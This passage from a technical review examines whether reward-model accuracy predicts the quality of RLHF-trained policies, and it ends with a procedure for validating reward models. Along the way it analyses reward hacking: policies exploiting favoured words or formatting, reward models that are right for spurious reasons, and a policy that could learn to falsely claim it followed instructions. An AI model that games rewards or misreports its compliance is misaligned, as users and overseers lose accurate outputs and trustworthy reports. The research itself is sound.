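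PPO should make exploitation easier than best-of-64 does, because training can make a favoured word much more common than it is in the SFT model's summaries. The human judgements fit this, since foreign reward models won in 8 of 10 combinations under PPO and 3 of 10 under best-of-64. But the human samples are small, and GPT-4, which judged all 30 combinations under PPO, found only 13 wins. Wu and colleagues also report no over-optimisation, because win rates did not clearly depend on KL divergence. That counts somewhat against an explanation based on over-optimisation, though a comparison across different reward models could easily miss over-optimisation.

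Wang, Du and colleagues tested more directly a similar idea, that a policy can exploit a reward model more easily if both come from the same pretrained model family. Their results did not support it. Reward models scored responses from their own family about 0.1 standard deviations too high, but this advantage existed before any optimisation, and neither best-of-n nor RLOO noticeably increased it. This is only indirect evidence about sharing a language, which is different from sharing a model family.

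The best way to test the explanation would be to plant a mistake in a reward model. A researcher could pick a harmless, fairly common Turkish word, change the ratings so that every summary containing it counts as good, and train one reward model on the altered ratings and another on the originals. The researcher would then use each reward model to train a Turkish policy and a German policy. If Wu and colleagues are right, the Turkish policy trained with the altered reward model should fill its summaries with the word, making them worse, while the German policy's summaries should change little.

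To find out whether this happens with ordinary ratings, the researcher could take the words with the largest bag-of-words weights, check whether they become more common during PPO, and replace them with neutral synonyms. If the reward falls but human judges see no difference, the policy has been exploiting those words.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A generative reward model's written explanation may reveal that it relies on an incidental cue before any policy exploits that cue. *R-Align* gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One reply is sympathetic and happens to use a bulleted list, while the other is clinical. A reward model picks the sympathetic reply because of the bullet points. Its choice is correct, but a policy trained with it could learn to write bulleted lists instead of sympathetic replies.

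The paper measures what it calls spurious correctness, the share of a reward model's correct verdicts whose reasons don't match a reference explanation. This share was much higher for RRM-32B than for Qwen3-14B. The policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed, while the one trained with Qwen3-14B improved.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, RRM-32B (%) | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B (%) | Spurious correctness, RRM-32B (%) | Spurious correctness, Qwen3-14B (%) |
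|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7 | 74.1 | 59.0 | 40.0 |
| RewardBench 2 | 88.5 | 87.9 | 36.7 | 20.1 |
| PPE-Preference | 65.1 | 65.2 | 62.4 | 36.9 |

Such high rates are possible because a comparison has only two possible verdicts, so a model that reasons badly still picks the correct one about half the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that correct answers with faulty reasoning are very rare in mathematics, where there are many possible wrong answers.

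*R-Align* also calculates a fidelity score, the share of all comparisons in which both the verdict and the reason are right. On HelpSteer3, the average performance of the trained policies had a correlation of 0.37 with accuracy and 0.95 with the fidelity score. The other two benchmarks gave similar results.

The paper doesn't state how many reward models these correlations cover, but the figures can be reproduced using seven: six with published policy results, plus RRM-32B. Much of the contrast depends on RRM-32B. Without it, the correlation is 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for the fidelity score. A developer using the fidelity score would have spotted the one disastrous reward model, but there is little evidence that the score is much better than accuracy at ranking the rest.

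Gemini-3-Pro, an AI model, wrote the reference explanations. For HelpSteer3 it combined human annotators' comments, and for the other benchmarks it was given the correct verdict and wrote a justification. It also judged whether each reward model's reasons matched these explanations. When Gemini-3-Pro was itself tested as a reward model, it had by far the lowest rates of spurious correctness (1.6% to 5.6%), as expected, since it was compared with its own explanations. Human annotators repeated the matching for 53 HelpSteer3 cases and Gemini-3-Pro agreed with them well (F1 score of 0.90), which supports its matching but not the quality of the explanations it wrote.

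The researchers then trained reward models to give correct reasons for their verdicts. They used reinforcement learning to train two versions of Qwen3-8B, one rewarded for correct verdicts and the other rewarded only when its reason also matched. They used each reward model to train a policy and averaged the results over eight benchmarks.

| Reward model | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 (%) | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 (%) | Spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 (%) | Policy's average score |
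|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 72.9 | 82.7 | 45.8 | 58.1 |
| Trained on verdicts | 72.9 | 89.2 | 44.6 | 57.6 |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 73.1 | 89.8 | 34.6 | 59.7 |

Training the reward model only on verdicts raised its accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 6.5 points, but the resulting policy was slightly worse. The version also trained on reasons had almost the same accuracy and produced a policy that scored 2.1 points higher. This is better evidence for checking reasons than the correlations are, because the reward models differ in little else. But on IFBench, a test of following instructions, the policy from the version trained on reasons scored lower than the verdict-only one, 26.9 compared with 30.3.

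Alibaba's Qwen team published a similar study the same month. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models' reasons with those that human annotators had written for HelpSteer3, so it did not rely on an AI model to decide which reasons were right. GPT-5 split the annotators' comments into separate points, and a Qwen model counted how many each reward model had found. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini found about half as many of the annotators' points as o3 did.

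In one case, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters. The annotators and o3 noticed that one response broke the limit. The smaller model preferred the other response because it used emoji and its heading said the ads were under 100 characters. A policy trained on such verdicts could learn to claim that it has followed an instruction when it hasn't.

Training the reward model on verdicts alone made its reasons worse. The share of human points they covered fell from 25% to 21%, and the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. When Wang, Liu and colleagues also rewarded the model for matching human reasons, its reasons covered 37% of the human points. A policy trained with this model scored 69.1% in creative writing, compared with 62.0% for one trained with the verdict-only model. On difficult general prompts, the scores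 were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping margins of error. But the model with better reasons was also more accurate, scoring 82.0% against 75.7% on the benchmark JudgeBench, so the improvement can't be attributed to its reasons alone.

A reward model's written reason may also not be what determined its verdict. The model can prefer a response for its formatting and then write a sensible justification, or make a sound choice and explain it badly. Editing the response is a more direct test. If the model stops preferring the sympathetic reply after someone removes its bullet points, the formatting affected the verdict, even if the written reason doesn't mention it.

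Having a reward model reason before its verdict doesn't reliably help the policy. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes experiments in which reasoning reward models did better on validation tasks than verdict-only ones, but this advantage shrank and often reversed when the models were used to train policies. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that verdict-only reward models led to a higher peak in policy quality in seven of eight matched comparisons. Policies trained with them also lost less quality after the peak, an average of 60 points compared with 130 on the Elo scale, which rates models by their wins and losses against each other. Training methods could account for some of the difference, because the verdict-only models were trained with supervised fine-tuning and the reasoning ones with GRPO. This is especially plausible if GRPO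 rewarded only correct verdicts, as in the training that made reasons worse in the Qwen team's study.

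## Comparisons across many reward models: when accuracy predicts and when it fails

The mechanisms described so far explain how an accurate reward model can produce a poor policy, but not how often this happens. To find out, researchers have ranked sets of reward models both by accuracy and by the quality of the policies they produce. The two rankings agreed closely in some studies and hardly at all in others.

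### Best-of-16 with 113 reward models

The largest comparison supports choosing reward models by accuracy. Malik and colleagues scored 113 reward models on RewardBench 2, including public models and ones they had trained themselves. They used Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, to write 16 responses to each prompt from seven other test sets, which cover mathematics, coding, factual questions, reasoning, instruction-following and chat. For each reward model, they calculated how well the responses it scored highest did on the seven tests.

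Pearson's r between the RewardBench 2 score and the average result was 0.87. If both quantities are normally distributed, this corresponds to a τ of about 0.67, so the reward model with the higher benchmark score gives the better result in about 84% of pairs.

The benchmark's questions on factual errors had the highest correlation with the average result, and its mathematics questions predicted results in mathematics and coding especially well. Prediction was weaker for the parts that test whether a reward model detects off-topic answers and whether it treats equally correct answers alike. None of the seven downstream tests measures those skills directly.

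The correlation of 0.87 also depended partly on the choice of policy. Malik and colleagues first tried stronger policies, such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, but too many of the policies' 16 responses were correct, so it mattered less which one a reward model picked. With these policies, results on the different tests did not correlate even with each other. The 0.87 figure therefore applies to a policy whose responses vary a lot in quality, and accuracy may predict less for a stronger one.

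RMB (2024), a benchmark that takes prompts from real chats and correct answers from an LLM judge, also reports a positive link between its scores and best-of-n results. *Personalized RewardBench* criticises such checks for relying on general-purpose judges or unrelated datasets. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) tested a broad range of reward models on a cleaned version of HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, and found that better reward models produced better-aligned policies.

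### Human votes on nine trained policies

LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) in 2024. LMArena runs Chatbot Arena, so it could use human votes to test the reward models and to judge the policies. PPE contains 16,038 human comparisons between responses from 20 chatbots and 2,555 prompts whose responses a program can check.

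To see which measures predict downstream results, the researchers had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Nine public reward models each picked the better responses, and the researchers used DPO to train one policy on each set of choices. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 blind votes comparing the policies.

Accuracy on the human comparisons predicted the policies' ratings better than any other measure. The correlation was highest (r = 0.80) when the researchers used each reward model's accuracy on its weakest category of prompts instead of its average accuracy. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any category. But they tried many combinations of measures and categories on only nine reward models, so luck probably inflated the highest correlation somewhat.

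The table shows accuracy on hard prompts, one of PPE's categories, next to the rating of the trained policy. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was rated 1178 before training.

| Reward model | Accuracy on hard prompts (%) | Policy's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6 | 1209 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4 | 1176 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1 | 1204 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0 | 1173 |
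| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6 | 1189 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3 | 1172 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1 | 1200 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6 | 1173 |

The most accurate reward model also produced the best policy. Kendall's τ between accuracy and policy rating is 0.53, but it falls to 0.19 without the two Athene models, so accuracy separated the two best reward models from the rest but only weakly predicted how the other seven ranked. Four of the nine policies were no better than the starting policy. The highest and lowest ratings also differ by only 44 points, which means that people would prefer the better policy about 56% of the time.

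LMArena also measured how well each reward model's scores ranked the 20 chatbots overall, but this measure was almost uncorrelated with the policies' ratings. On hard prompts, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked the chatbots better than the other eight reward models did, although it was the least accurate on individual comparisons. Averaging over thousands of responses cancels many of a reward model's mistakes, but DPO trains the policy on its individual choices, including the wrong ones.

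### The same reward models under PPO

Malik and colleagues also ran PPO with 17 reward models, again with Tulu 3 8B SFT as the policy. This time the benchmark score predicted the trained policy's performance poorly, and model lineage was a large part of the reason. A model's lineage is the series of models from which it was trained. Malik and colleagues treat Tulu 3 8B SFT and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as separate lineages; the two share a base model, but different developers fine-tuned them.

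The 17 reward models also differed in their training data, and the table groups them by it. Some were trained on the Tulu preference data, whose prompts the researchers also used for PPO, some on a separate collection called Skywork, and some on both. The policy averaged 54.1 before PPO. The two result columns come from different sets of tests, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
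|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu lineage, data including PPO prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but trained on reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu lineage, Skywork data only | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama Instruct lineage | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The nine reward models in the first row produced almost equally good policies, although their benchmark scores differed by up to 19 points. For these nine, τ between benchmark score and PPO result is −0.25 when recalculated from the published results, and the best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.5. Under best-of-16, τ for the same nine is 0.47, so they differed in how well they ranked the policy's responses.

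Something other than the reward model may have limited the PPO results. When the Tulu developers applied DPO to the same preference data, without a reward model, the policy reached 60.3. Malik and colleagues also reported the best checkpoint from several settings for each reward model, which would hide a decline late in training. A developer who runs PPO once with fixed settings might see larger differences between reward models.

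Accuracy did identify the bad reward models. Including the three trained on reversed preferences raises r from −0.26 to 0.88 and τ from −0.25 to 0.32. Most of the change in r comes from the worst of the three, which brought the policy down to 38.0.

Of the 17 reward models, the Llama-based ones had the highest benchmark scores and gave the three best results under best-of-16, but PPO with them improved the policy by at most 2.3 points. The top-scoring model gave the best result under best-of-16 but the third worst under PPO, where it added 0.4 points, compared with 6.6 for the best reward model under PPO. Across all 17, the rank correlation (τ) between benchmark score and policy performance is 0.65 for best-of-16 and −0.12 for PPO.

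A few of the runs allow closer comparisons, because the reward models had the same learning rate and each trained for one epoch:

- Two Tulu-based reward models trained on the Tulu data scored 58.9 and 60.0 on the benchmark and produced policies that scored 60.3 and 59.5.
- A Llama-based reward model trained on the same data scored 69.5, but its policy reached only 56.4.
- A Tulu-based reward model trained only on Skywork data scored 65.8, and its policy reached 58.5.

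Changing the lineage therefore lowered the policy's score by 3 to 4 points, and changing the data lowered it by 1 to 2. Adding Skywork data to the Tulu data did no harm, since a Tulu-based reward model trained on both produced a policy that scored 60.4.

Malik and colleagues don't explain why lineage matters. The Llama-based reward models did well under best-of-16, so they could clearly judge the starting policy's responses. They may have become less accurate later, as the policy's writing changed. Their rewards may also have been on a different scale, which would change the effect of the KL penalty. The researchers repeated the runs with a weaker penalty and still found the gap, but they tried only one other value.

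They also found that reward models slightly favour text from their own lineage. This is unlikely to be the explanation, because adding the same bonus to all the policy's responses doesn't affect training.

Lineage may matter less in other settings. When Wang, Du and colleagues trained a Qwen policy and a Llama policy with reward models from both families, each policy exploited the two reward models to a similar extent.

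### The accuracy paradox

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that moderately accurate reward models produce better policies than highly accurate ones. If they are right, a developer should sometimes avoid the most accurate reward model.

Their policies were three sizes of T5, an older Google language model, all with fewer than a billion parameters. They trained these to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions from QA-Feedback, a dataset with 3,853 training questions. To reward relevance, factuality and completeness, the researchers trained a separate classifier for each and saved copies at different points in its training, which gave them reward models of varying accuracy. They then ran PPO with the copies and scored the resulting policies with another reward model.

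| Task | Training steps | Accuracy of the reward models (%) | Accuracy of the evaluating model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 2–2,852 | 49–69 | 69.6 |
| Factuality | 2–1,256 | 64–77 | 77.8 |
| Completeness | 30–5,730 | 44–70 | 70.9 |

A reward model of intermediate accuracy produced the best policy in all three tasks and for all three policy sizes, but the design has several weaknesses.

The model that scored the policies was less than one percentage point more accurate than the best reward model it was used to assess. A lower score could therefore mean that the policy was worse or that the scoring model was wrong. Chen and colleagues did not have human judges check the answers.

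Even if accuracy made no difference, the best policy would usually come from a reward model of intermediate accuracy. If chance alone decided which of ten equally good saved copies produced the best policy, it would be the most accurate copy only one time in ten. The paper lists a single random seed and plots its main results as surfaces without margins of error, so readers can't tell whether the peaks are larger than the noise. In Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, the best policy also came from a reward model with a middling score, but the nine policies in that group were within 1.2 points of each other.

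Accuracy also changed with training time. A classifier's score distribution shifts as it trains, so a copy saved early may differ from a later one in how often it gives a positive reward and how much its rewards vary. Chen and colleagues found such differences, but they varied by task. For relevance, the reward model that produced the best policy gave higher and more variable rewards than the most accurate one. For factuality, its rewards were higher but less variable, and for completeness, they were lower but more variable.

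Chen and colleagues attribute the result to overfitting, but they measured accuracy on test data, where an overfitted reward model should do worse, not better. Their explanation could still hold if the reward models became better at judging answers like those in the dataset and worse at judging the policy's answers. To test this, they would have needed to measure accuracy on the policy's answers.

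The experiment is consistent with the evidence that the most accurate reward model is not always the best, but it doesn't establish that a moderate level of accuracy is ideal. The researchers note that they used one dataset, small policies and one reward model architecture.

### Personalised alignment

A personalised reward model predicts what a particular user would prefer. Training a separate policy for every user would be expensive, so *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studies reward-guided decoding, which leaves the policy unchanged. At each step, the system takes the policy's most probable next tokens, adds a multiple of the reward to each token's log probability, and chooses the token with the highest total.

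One study compared several personalised methods with reward models shared by all users. Its main result is a rank correlation (τ) of 0.08 to 0.31 between a reward model's accuracy and "policy accuracy", measured on preferences between summaries. On PRISM, a dataset of more varied preferences, τ was 0.17 to 0.29.

Policy accuracy is the share of existing response pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher combined score from the policy and the reward model, so it doesn't measure the quality of what the policy writes. An accurate reward model can still have little effect on which response scores higher if its rewards are small compared with the differences in log-probability.

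The PRISM figures are also noisy. To save computation, Rezk and colleagues used one comparison for each of 139 users, so an accuracy near 70% has a margin of error of about 8 points. The most accurate reward model scored 77.9% on this sample but 64.5% on the full test set. Noise of this size would lower τ even if accuracy were a good predictor.

Another of their experiments did test the policy's writing, by having it title research papers from their abstracts. The researchers counted how many words each title shared with the original title (a measure called ROUGE-1). The τ between reward model accuracy and this score ranged from −0.15 to −0.11 across the four policy sizes, so accuracy did not help predict the score.

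In one case, a shared reward model was 85% accurate and a personalised one 66%, but their ROUGE-1 scores differed by at most 0.03 points at every policy size. This could be because the rewards rarely changed which token the system chose. The method also requires reward models to score unfinished text, which most are not trained to do. Rezk and colleagues acknowledge this problem but found similar results with GenARM, a reward model designed to score individual tokens. ROUGE-1 is also a rough measure because it counts overlapping words, and a good title can use different words from the author's.

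*Personalized RewardBench* reports a closer match between reward model accuracy on its own test and policy performance. Each of the test's 2,830 pairs contains one response that meets a user's stated criteria and one that violates them, and human annotators rated both kinds highly for general quality. The researchers used six reward models with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct as the policy, and a larger Qwen model judged whether the policy's responses met the user's criteria.

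Spearman's ρ between accuracy and the result was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Both values are higher than for the two earlier sets of personalised preferences, but six reward models are too few to show that the difference is real. The paper's narrow margins of error apply to each accuracy score, not to the correlation.

The two results convert to Kendall's τ values of 0.20 and 0.33, hardly higher than those that Rezk and colleagues describe as a crisis. The most accurate reward model produced the best results with both methods, so a developer who relied on the benchmark would have chosen well. But the least accurate one, at 54%, came second both times. PPO made two of the six policies worse, perhaps because the researchers used no KL penalty.

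### Counselling dialogue

The correlation was stronger for *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a specialised benchmark that tests reward models on conversations from cognitive behavioural therapy. It has 13,893 prompts based on 118 cases, each with six sessions. The correct response is the counsellor's reply in the original case. The wrong responses come from language models instructed to make subtle mistakes, such as judging the client or not listening.

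The researchers then used best-of-16 with four policies and measured how similar the selected replies were to a reference counsellor's reply with BERTScore, an automatic measure. Spearman's ρ between the benchmark ranking and the BERTScore results was 0.70. It was 0.63 for RewardBench 2, which has no counselling section.

The paper doesn't state how many reward models it used for these correlations, but its p-values are consistent with nine. With nine models, swapping two neighbours in one of the rankings can change ρ from 0.63 to 0.70, so there is little evidence that the specialised benchmark predicts better.

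The benchmark and the downstream measure also both favour replies that resemble a counsellor's, so part of their agreement may come from how Zhou and colleagues defined quality. They acknowledge that BERTScore doesn't fully capture whether a reply is therapeutically appropriate.

### Why the results differ

The comparisons differ in the range of reward models, the optimisation method, the match between reward model and policy, and how closely the accuracy test resembles the eventual use. The table also includes four sets of results from earlier sections. Values of r and ρ are usually higher than τ for the same data, so the last column gives only a rough comparison.

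| Comparison | Range of quality | Optimiser | Reward model and policy | Accuracy test and final use | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues, 113 reward models | Very wide | Best-of-16 | Various lineages | Similar skills | r = 0.87 |
| The same study, 12 reward models | Very wide | PPO | Same lineage and prompts | Similar skills | τ = 0.32 |
| The same study, 9 of those 12 | Fair to good | PPO | Same lineage and prompts | Similar skills | τ = −0.25 |
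| The same study, all 17 in PPO | Very wide | PPO | Some mismatched | Similar skills | τ = −0.12 |
| LMArena, 9 | Narrow | DPO | Various lineages | Human votes in both | τ = 0.53 |
| Wen and colleagues, 10 | Varied through label errors | Best-of-1,280; PPO | Same starting model for all reward models | Same reference reward | τ = 0.66; 0.47 |
| Shang and colleagues, 13 | Wide | RLOO | Various lineages | Same prompts and reference reward | ρ = −0.21 to 0.34 |
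| Wu and colleagues, 6 | Narrow | Best-of-64 | Same base model, mostly different languages | Human ratings, then an LLM judge | τ = 0.10 |
| Zhou and colleagues, probably 9 | Wide | Best-of-16 | Various lineages | Counsellors' replies in both | ρ = 0.70 |
| *Personalized RewardBench*, 6 | Wide | Best-of-16; PPO | Different lineages | Same users' criteria | ρ = 0.26; 0.37 |
| Rezk and colleagues, ranking of existing pairs | Wide | Reward-guided decoding | Same model family | Same kind of preferences | τ = 0.08 to 0.31 |
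| The same study, written titles | Wide | Reward-guided decoding | Same model family | Preferred titles, then word overlap | τ = −0.15 to −0.11 |

The effect of the optimiser has the best support, because Malik and colleagues tested best-of-16 sampling and PPO with the same 17 reward models and the same policy. Accuracy predicted the best-of-16 results well and the PPO results badly. Wen and colleagues found a smaller difference in the same direction. In *Personalized RewardBench* the correlation was slightly higher for PPO, but the two results differ by only one pair of reward models.

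Accuracy can separate good reward models from bad ones even when it can't rank the good ones. Among Malik and colleagues' matched reward models, accuracy agrees somewhat with PPO results when the three bad models are included, but not when they are left out. LMArena's τ similarly depends on its two best reward models.

The idea that similarity between the test and the final use matters is mostly inferred from comparing studies. Such similarity could explain why LMArena and Zhou and colleagues found fairly strong agreement, since each used the same kind of standard for both. But Shang and colleagues also used the same reference reward and prompts for both measurements and found weak correlations, so a close match evidently isn't enough when the optimiser is a policy-gradient method.

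LMArena's result may apply more to best-of-n than to PPO, even though it involved training. In its DPO runs, the reward models scored only responses written by the starting policy, as in best-of-n, so the policy could not find new responses that a reward model overrates. No one ran PPO with the same nine reward models, so this explanation is untested.

A narrow range of quality probably explains only part of the low agreement in Wu and colleagues' experiment. Even among Malik and colleagues' nine better reward models, τ was 0.47 under best-of-16, well above Wu and colleagues' 0.10. Wu and colleagues had only six reward models, which were closer in accuracy and were used mostly outside their training language.

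The evidence on lineage comes from one policy and three Llama-based reward models. Malik and colleagues did not use those reward models to train a Llama Instruct policy. If such a policy improved as much as the Tulu policy did with Tulu-based reward models, the lineage mismatch would be the likely cause of the Llama-based models' weak results. Otherwise, those reward models may simply be unsuitable for PPO.

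## How to validate a reward model before using it

Tests of a reward model can take anywhere from minutes to days, so it makes sense to run the quickest first and the slowest only on the candidates that remain. Malik and colleagues reported that scoring an 8-billion-parameter reward model on RewardBench 2 took about 8 minutes, while training one took 64 GPU-hours per epoch. A single PPO run took two days on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours, about 25 times the compute needed to test the accuracy of 160 reward models. They conclude that a high accuracy score is necessary but not sufficient for strong RLHF results.

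### Rejecting bad candidates

Accuracy is most useful for catching reward models that barely work, such as the three that Malik and colleagues trained on reversed preferences. A developer should compare a reward model's accuracy with that of guessing. Where the data allow, they should also turn good-or-bad ratings into pairs of responses to the same prompt, so that the model cannot raise its accuracy by recognising easy prompts.

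A rule that always picks the longer response is another useful baseline. If a reward model is less accurate than this rule, that is a reason to examine the pairs where people preferred the shorter response. A reward model that is right on 90% of the pairs where people preferred the longer response and on 30% of the others is mostly measuring length, and a policy trained on it could learn to pad its answers. Falling below the baseline isn't enough reason to reject a reward model, though, since some reward models in the 2024 transfer experiment did so and still improved the policy.

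With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about ±10 points, which is enough to identify a reward model that is close to guessing. Comparing two decent reward models takes far more data. If one is right on 75% of pairs and the other on 72%, a developer who tests them on separate sets needs about 1,700 pairs in each set to reduce the margin of error on the difference to 3 points.

Testing two reward models on the same pairs saves most of the labels. When they agree on a pair, they are both right or both wrong, so a label can't show which is better. If they agree on 800 of 1,000 pairs, the developer needs labels for only the other 200. A 3-point difference in accuracy then means that one reward model is right on 115 of those pairs and the other on 85. Two equally good reward models would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise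 Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) collects judgements only where two reward models disagree most. Such pairs are unusual, so they help to compare reward models but don't give an estimate of either one's accuracy.

### Scoring the policy's own responses

The next tests use responses from the policy that the developer wants to improve. The developer can sample 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and score the same 8,000 responses with every candidate reward model.

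Labeling some of the policy's own responses makes it possible to measure the reward model's accuracy on them. People or a stronger model can supply the labels. *RLAnything* (2026) tests a reward model this way for agents that operate a computer. The policy attempts each task 16 times, and the reward model's verdict on each step is compared with the majority vote of a stronger model. The paper also measures how well the reward model predicts whether the attempt succeeds, which needs no judge.

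The evidence is mixed on whether testing reward models on the policy's own responses improves the choice between them. In Wen and colleagues' 2024 experiment, it helped slightly with PPO but not with best-of-n, and extra responses per prompt added little. A developer with few labels could reasonably skip this step and use the policy's responses for two tests that need no labels.

One check is to read the policy's responses that score furthest above the others for the same prompt. If the policy writes a certain kind of bad response once in a thousand times, 8,000 samples will contain about eight of them, and a reward model that badly overrates them will rank them among the highest. The same error would barely lower the reward model's score on an ordinary accuracy test. Reading the top responses can still miss rarer problems, since a response that occurs once in 10,000 times has only a 55%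 chance of appearing in the 8,000 samples.

A second check is to measure how widely the scores vary within each prompt. Dividing the average variance within a prompt by the variance of all the scores gives a ratio that can be compared across reward models with different scales. In Razin and colleagues' main experiment, this ratio was 0.11 for the compressed reward model and at least 0.31 for the five ordinary ones. No study has established a minimum, so a low ratio is a sign that training may be slow, not a reason to reject a candidate. The same scores can also be used to calculate harm-aware accuracy on any labelled pairs.

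How much the spread of a reward model's scores matters depends on the optimiser. Best-of-n ignores it, and GRPO usually rescales the scores for each prompt. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) goes further and trains the policy only on the ranking of its responses, discarding the size of the rewards. On tasks such as summarisation and chat, it reached similar policy quality in substantially fewer steps than GRPO. With an optimiser like this, a reward model with compressed scores would do no harm, but a difference between two scores that is only noise would count as much as any other.

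Generative reward models allow one more test at this stage, which is to check whether the reasons for their verdicts are sound.

### A trial with the intended optimiser

None of these tests show how the reward model behaves once the policy starts to change. To find that out, the developer needs a short training run with the policy, optimiser and KL penalty planned for the full run. A run a tenth as long as Malik and colleagues' would take about 77 GPU-hours, so a developer could try five candidate reward models with half the compute of one full run.

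Evaluating the trained policy requires a measure other than the reward model, because the reward can keep rising while the policy collapses, as it did in one of the runs in *R-Align*. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against evaluating a policy only with the reward model that trained it. It recommends new human preferences, other reward models, factual checks or prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. It also suggests a length-adjusted win rate, which would reveal whether a policy had only learned to write longer answers.

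The developer should evaluate several policy checkpoints, because a single result at the end doesn't show whether the policy is still improving or already past its best. A short trial can end before over-optimisation begins, so the same outside checks need to continue during the full run.

Many researchers use DPO for this kind of trial because it takes less compute than PPO. For example, *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (November 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO on preferences from different reward models and tested the policies on two chat benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. With preferences from a general LLM judge, the policy's average score fell from 40.3 to 37.7, which is the kind of failure a trial should catch. But a DPO trial like this one can't reveal mistakes in the reward model that a policy would find during PPO.

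*Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (Wang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) objects to judging reward models by training policies. A good reward model may look bad because the training was unstable or the settings were wrong, and a flawed one may look good because the policy exploited it. An outside judge mostly deals with the exploitation. Unstable training and wrong settings are a serious problem for a benchmark meant to rank reward models for everyone. They matter less to a developer who will use the same settings in the full run, although repeating the trial with another random seed is still worthwhile.

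If two policies each beat the SFT model about 60% of the time, the trial needs about 2,000 prompts to measure the difference between their win rates to within 3 points. It needs about half as many if the judge compares the two policies directly.

### Choosing a source language from results in other languages

Wu and colleagues suggest a way to choose a reward model for a new language without ratings in that language. They found that a source language that worked well for one target language usually worked well for others, especially under best-of-n. A developer could therefore choose the source language that worked best for other target languages.

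Their summarisation results can be used to test this advice. For each of the six policies, suppose the developer knows the best-of-64 win rates for the other five and picks the reward model with the highest average across them. With PaLM-2-L as the judge, the developer would pick the English reward model every time. That model was the best for all six policies, so the selection loss is zero, compared with 4.1 points for choosing by accuracy in the target language and 4.4 for choosing at random. These losses and those in the table below are calculated from the published accuracies and win rates.

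The loss of zero overstates how well the method works, because the same reward model won all six times. GPT-4's judgements are a harder test, since GPT-4 ranked the Turkish reward model first for two policies and the English one first for four. They also allow a comparison of best-of-64 with PPO under the same judge. The table shows the average selection loss in points of win rate.

| How the developer chooses | Loss under best-of-64 | Loss under PPO |
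|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Highest accuracy in the target language | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| Best-of-64 results for the other five policies | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| PPO results for the other five policies | 7.1 | 0.2 |

Results for other policies were a much better guide than accuracy, but only when they came from the same optimiser. A developer who chose a reward model by best-of-64 results and then ran PPO would have done no better than one who chose by accuracy. Choosing by PPO results and then using best-of-64 would have been worse, because the Vietnamese reward model always had the best PPO results, and choosing it for best-of-64 lost more than choosing at random.

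If the developer runs best-of-64 on the target policy itself and picks the reward model that performs best, the average loss under PPO is still 2.4 points, so the mismatch doesn't come from using other languages.

A developer may not need results for five other policies. Choosing a reward model by its results for just one other policy loses 0.8 points under best-of-64 and 0.6 under PPO, averaged over all possible combinations. The developer could therefore run the trial in whichever language has the most reliable judges.

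These results come from six reward models and six policies built on the same base model, so the exact losses may not apply elsewhere. A developer with no results in any language has little basis for choosing one, except that English did well. Wu and colleagues call English a decent choice because English reward models are the easiest to obtain and usually ranked high. Later results by Hong and colleagues also favour English.

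The same problem with best-of-n trials appears in a different setting among Malik and colleagues' 17 reward models. Choosing the model that performs best under best-of-16, which is also the most accurate, loses 6.2 points under PPO, while choosing at random loses 3.6 on average. A best-of-n trial is therefore a good final test for a system that will use best-of-n, but before policy-gradient training it is only another way to screen candidates.

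### Reporting the results

Benchmark makers increasingly check whether their scores predict policy performance. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) introduces a benchmark with six tasks for different aspects of quality and reports that its scores correlate strongly with the performance of aligned models. *Personalized RewardBench* makes a similar comparison using best-of-n and PPO.

A correlation is more useful when reported with the number of reward models used to calculate it and a measure of its uncertainty. Recalculating it on random subsets of the prompts shows how much it depends on the choice of prompts. Leaving out each reward model in turn shows whether one of them is responsible for the result, as the English reward model was for the German policy. With only six or ten reward models, the second check usually matters more.

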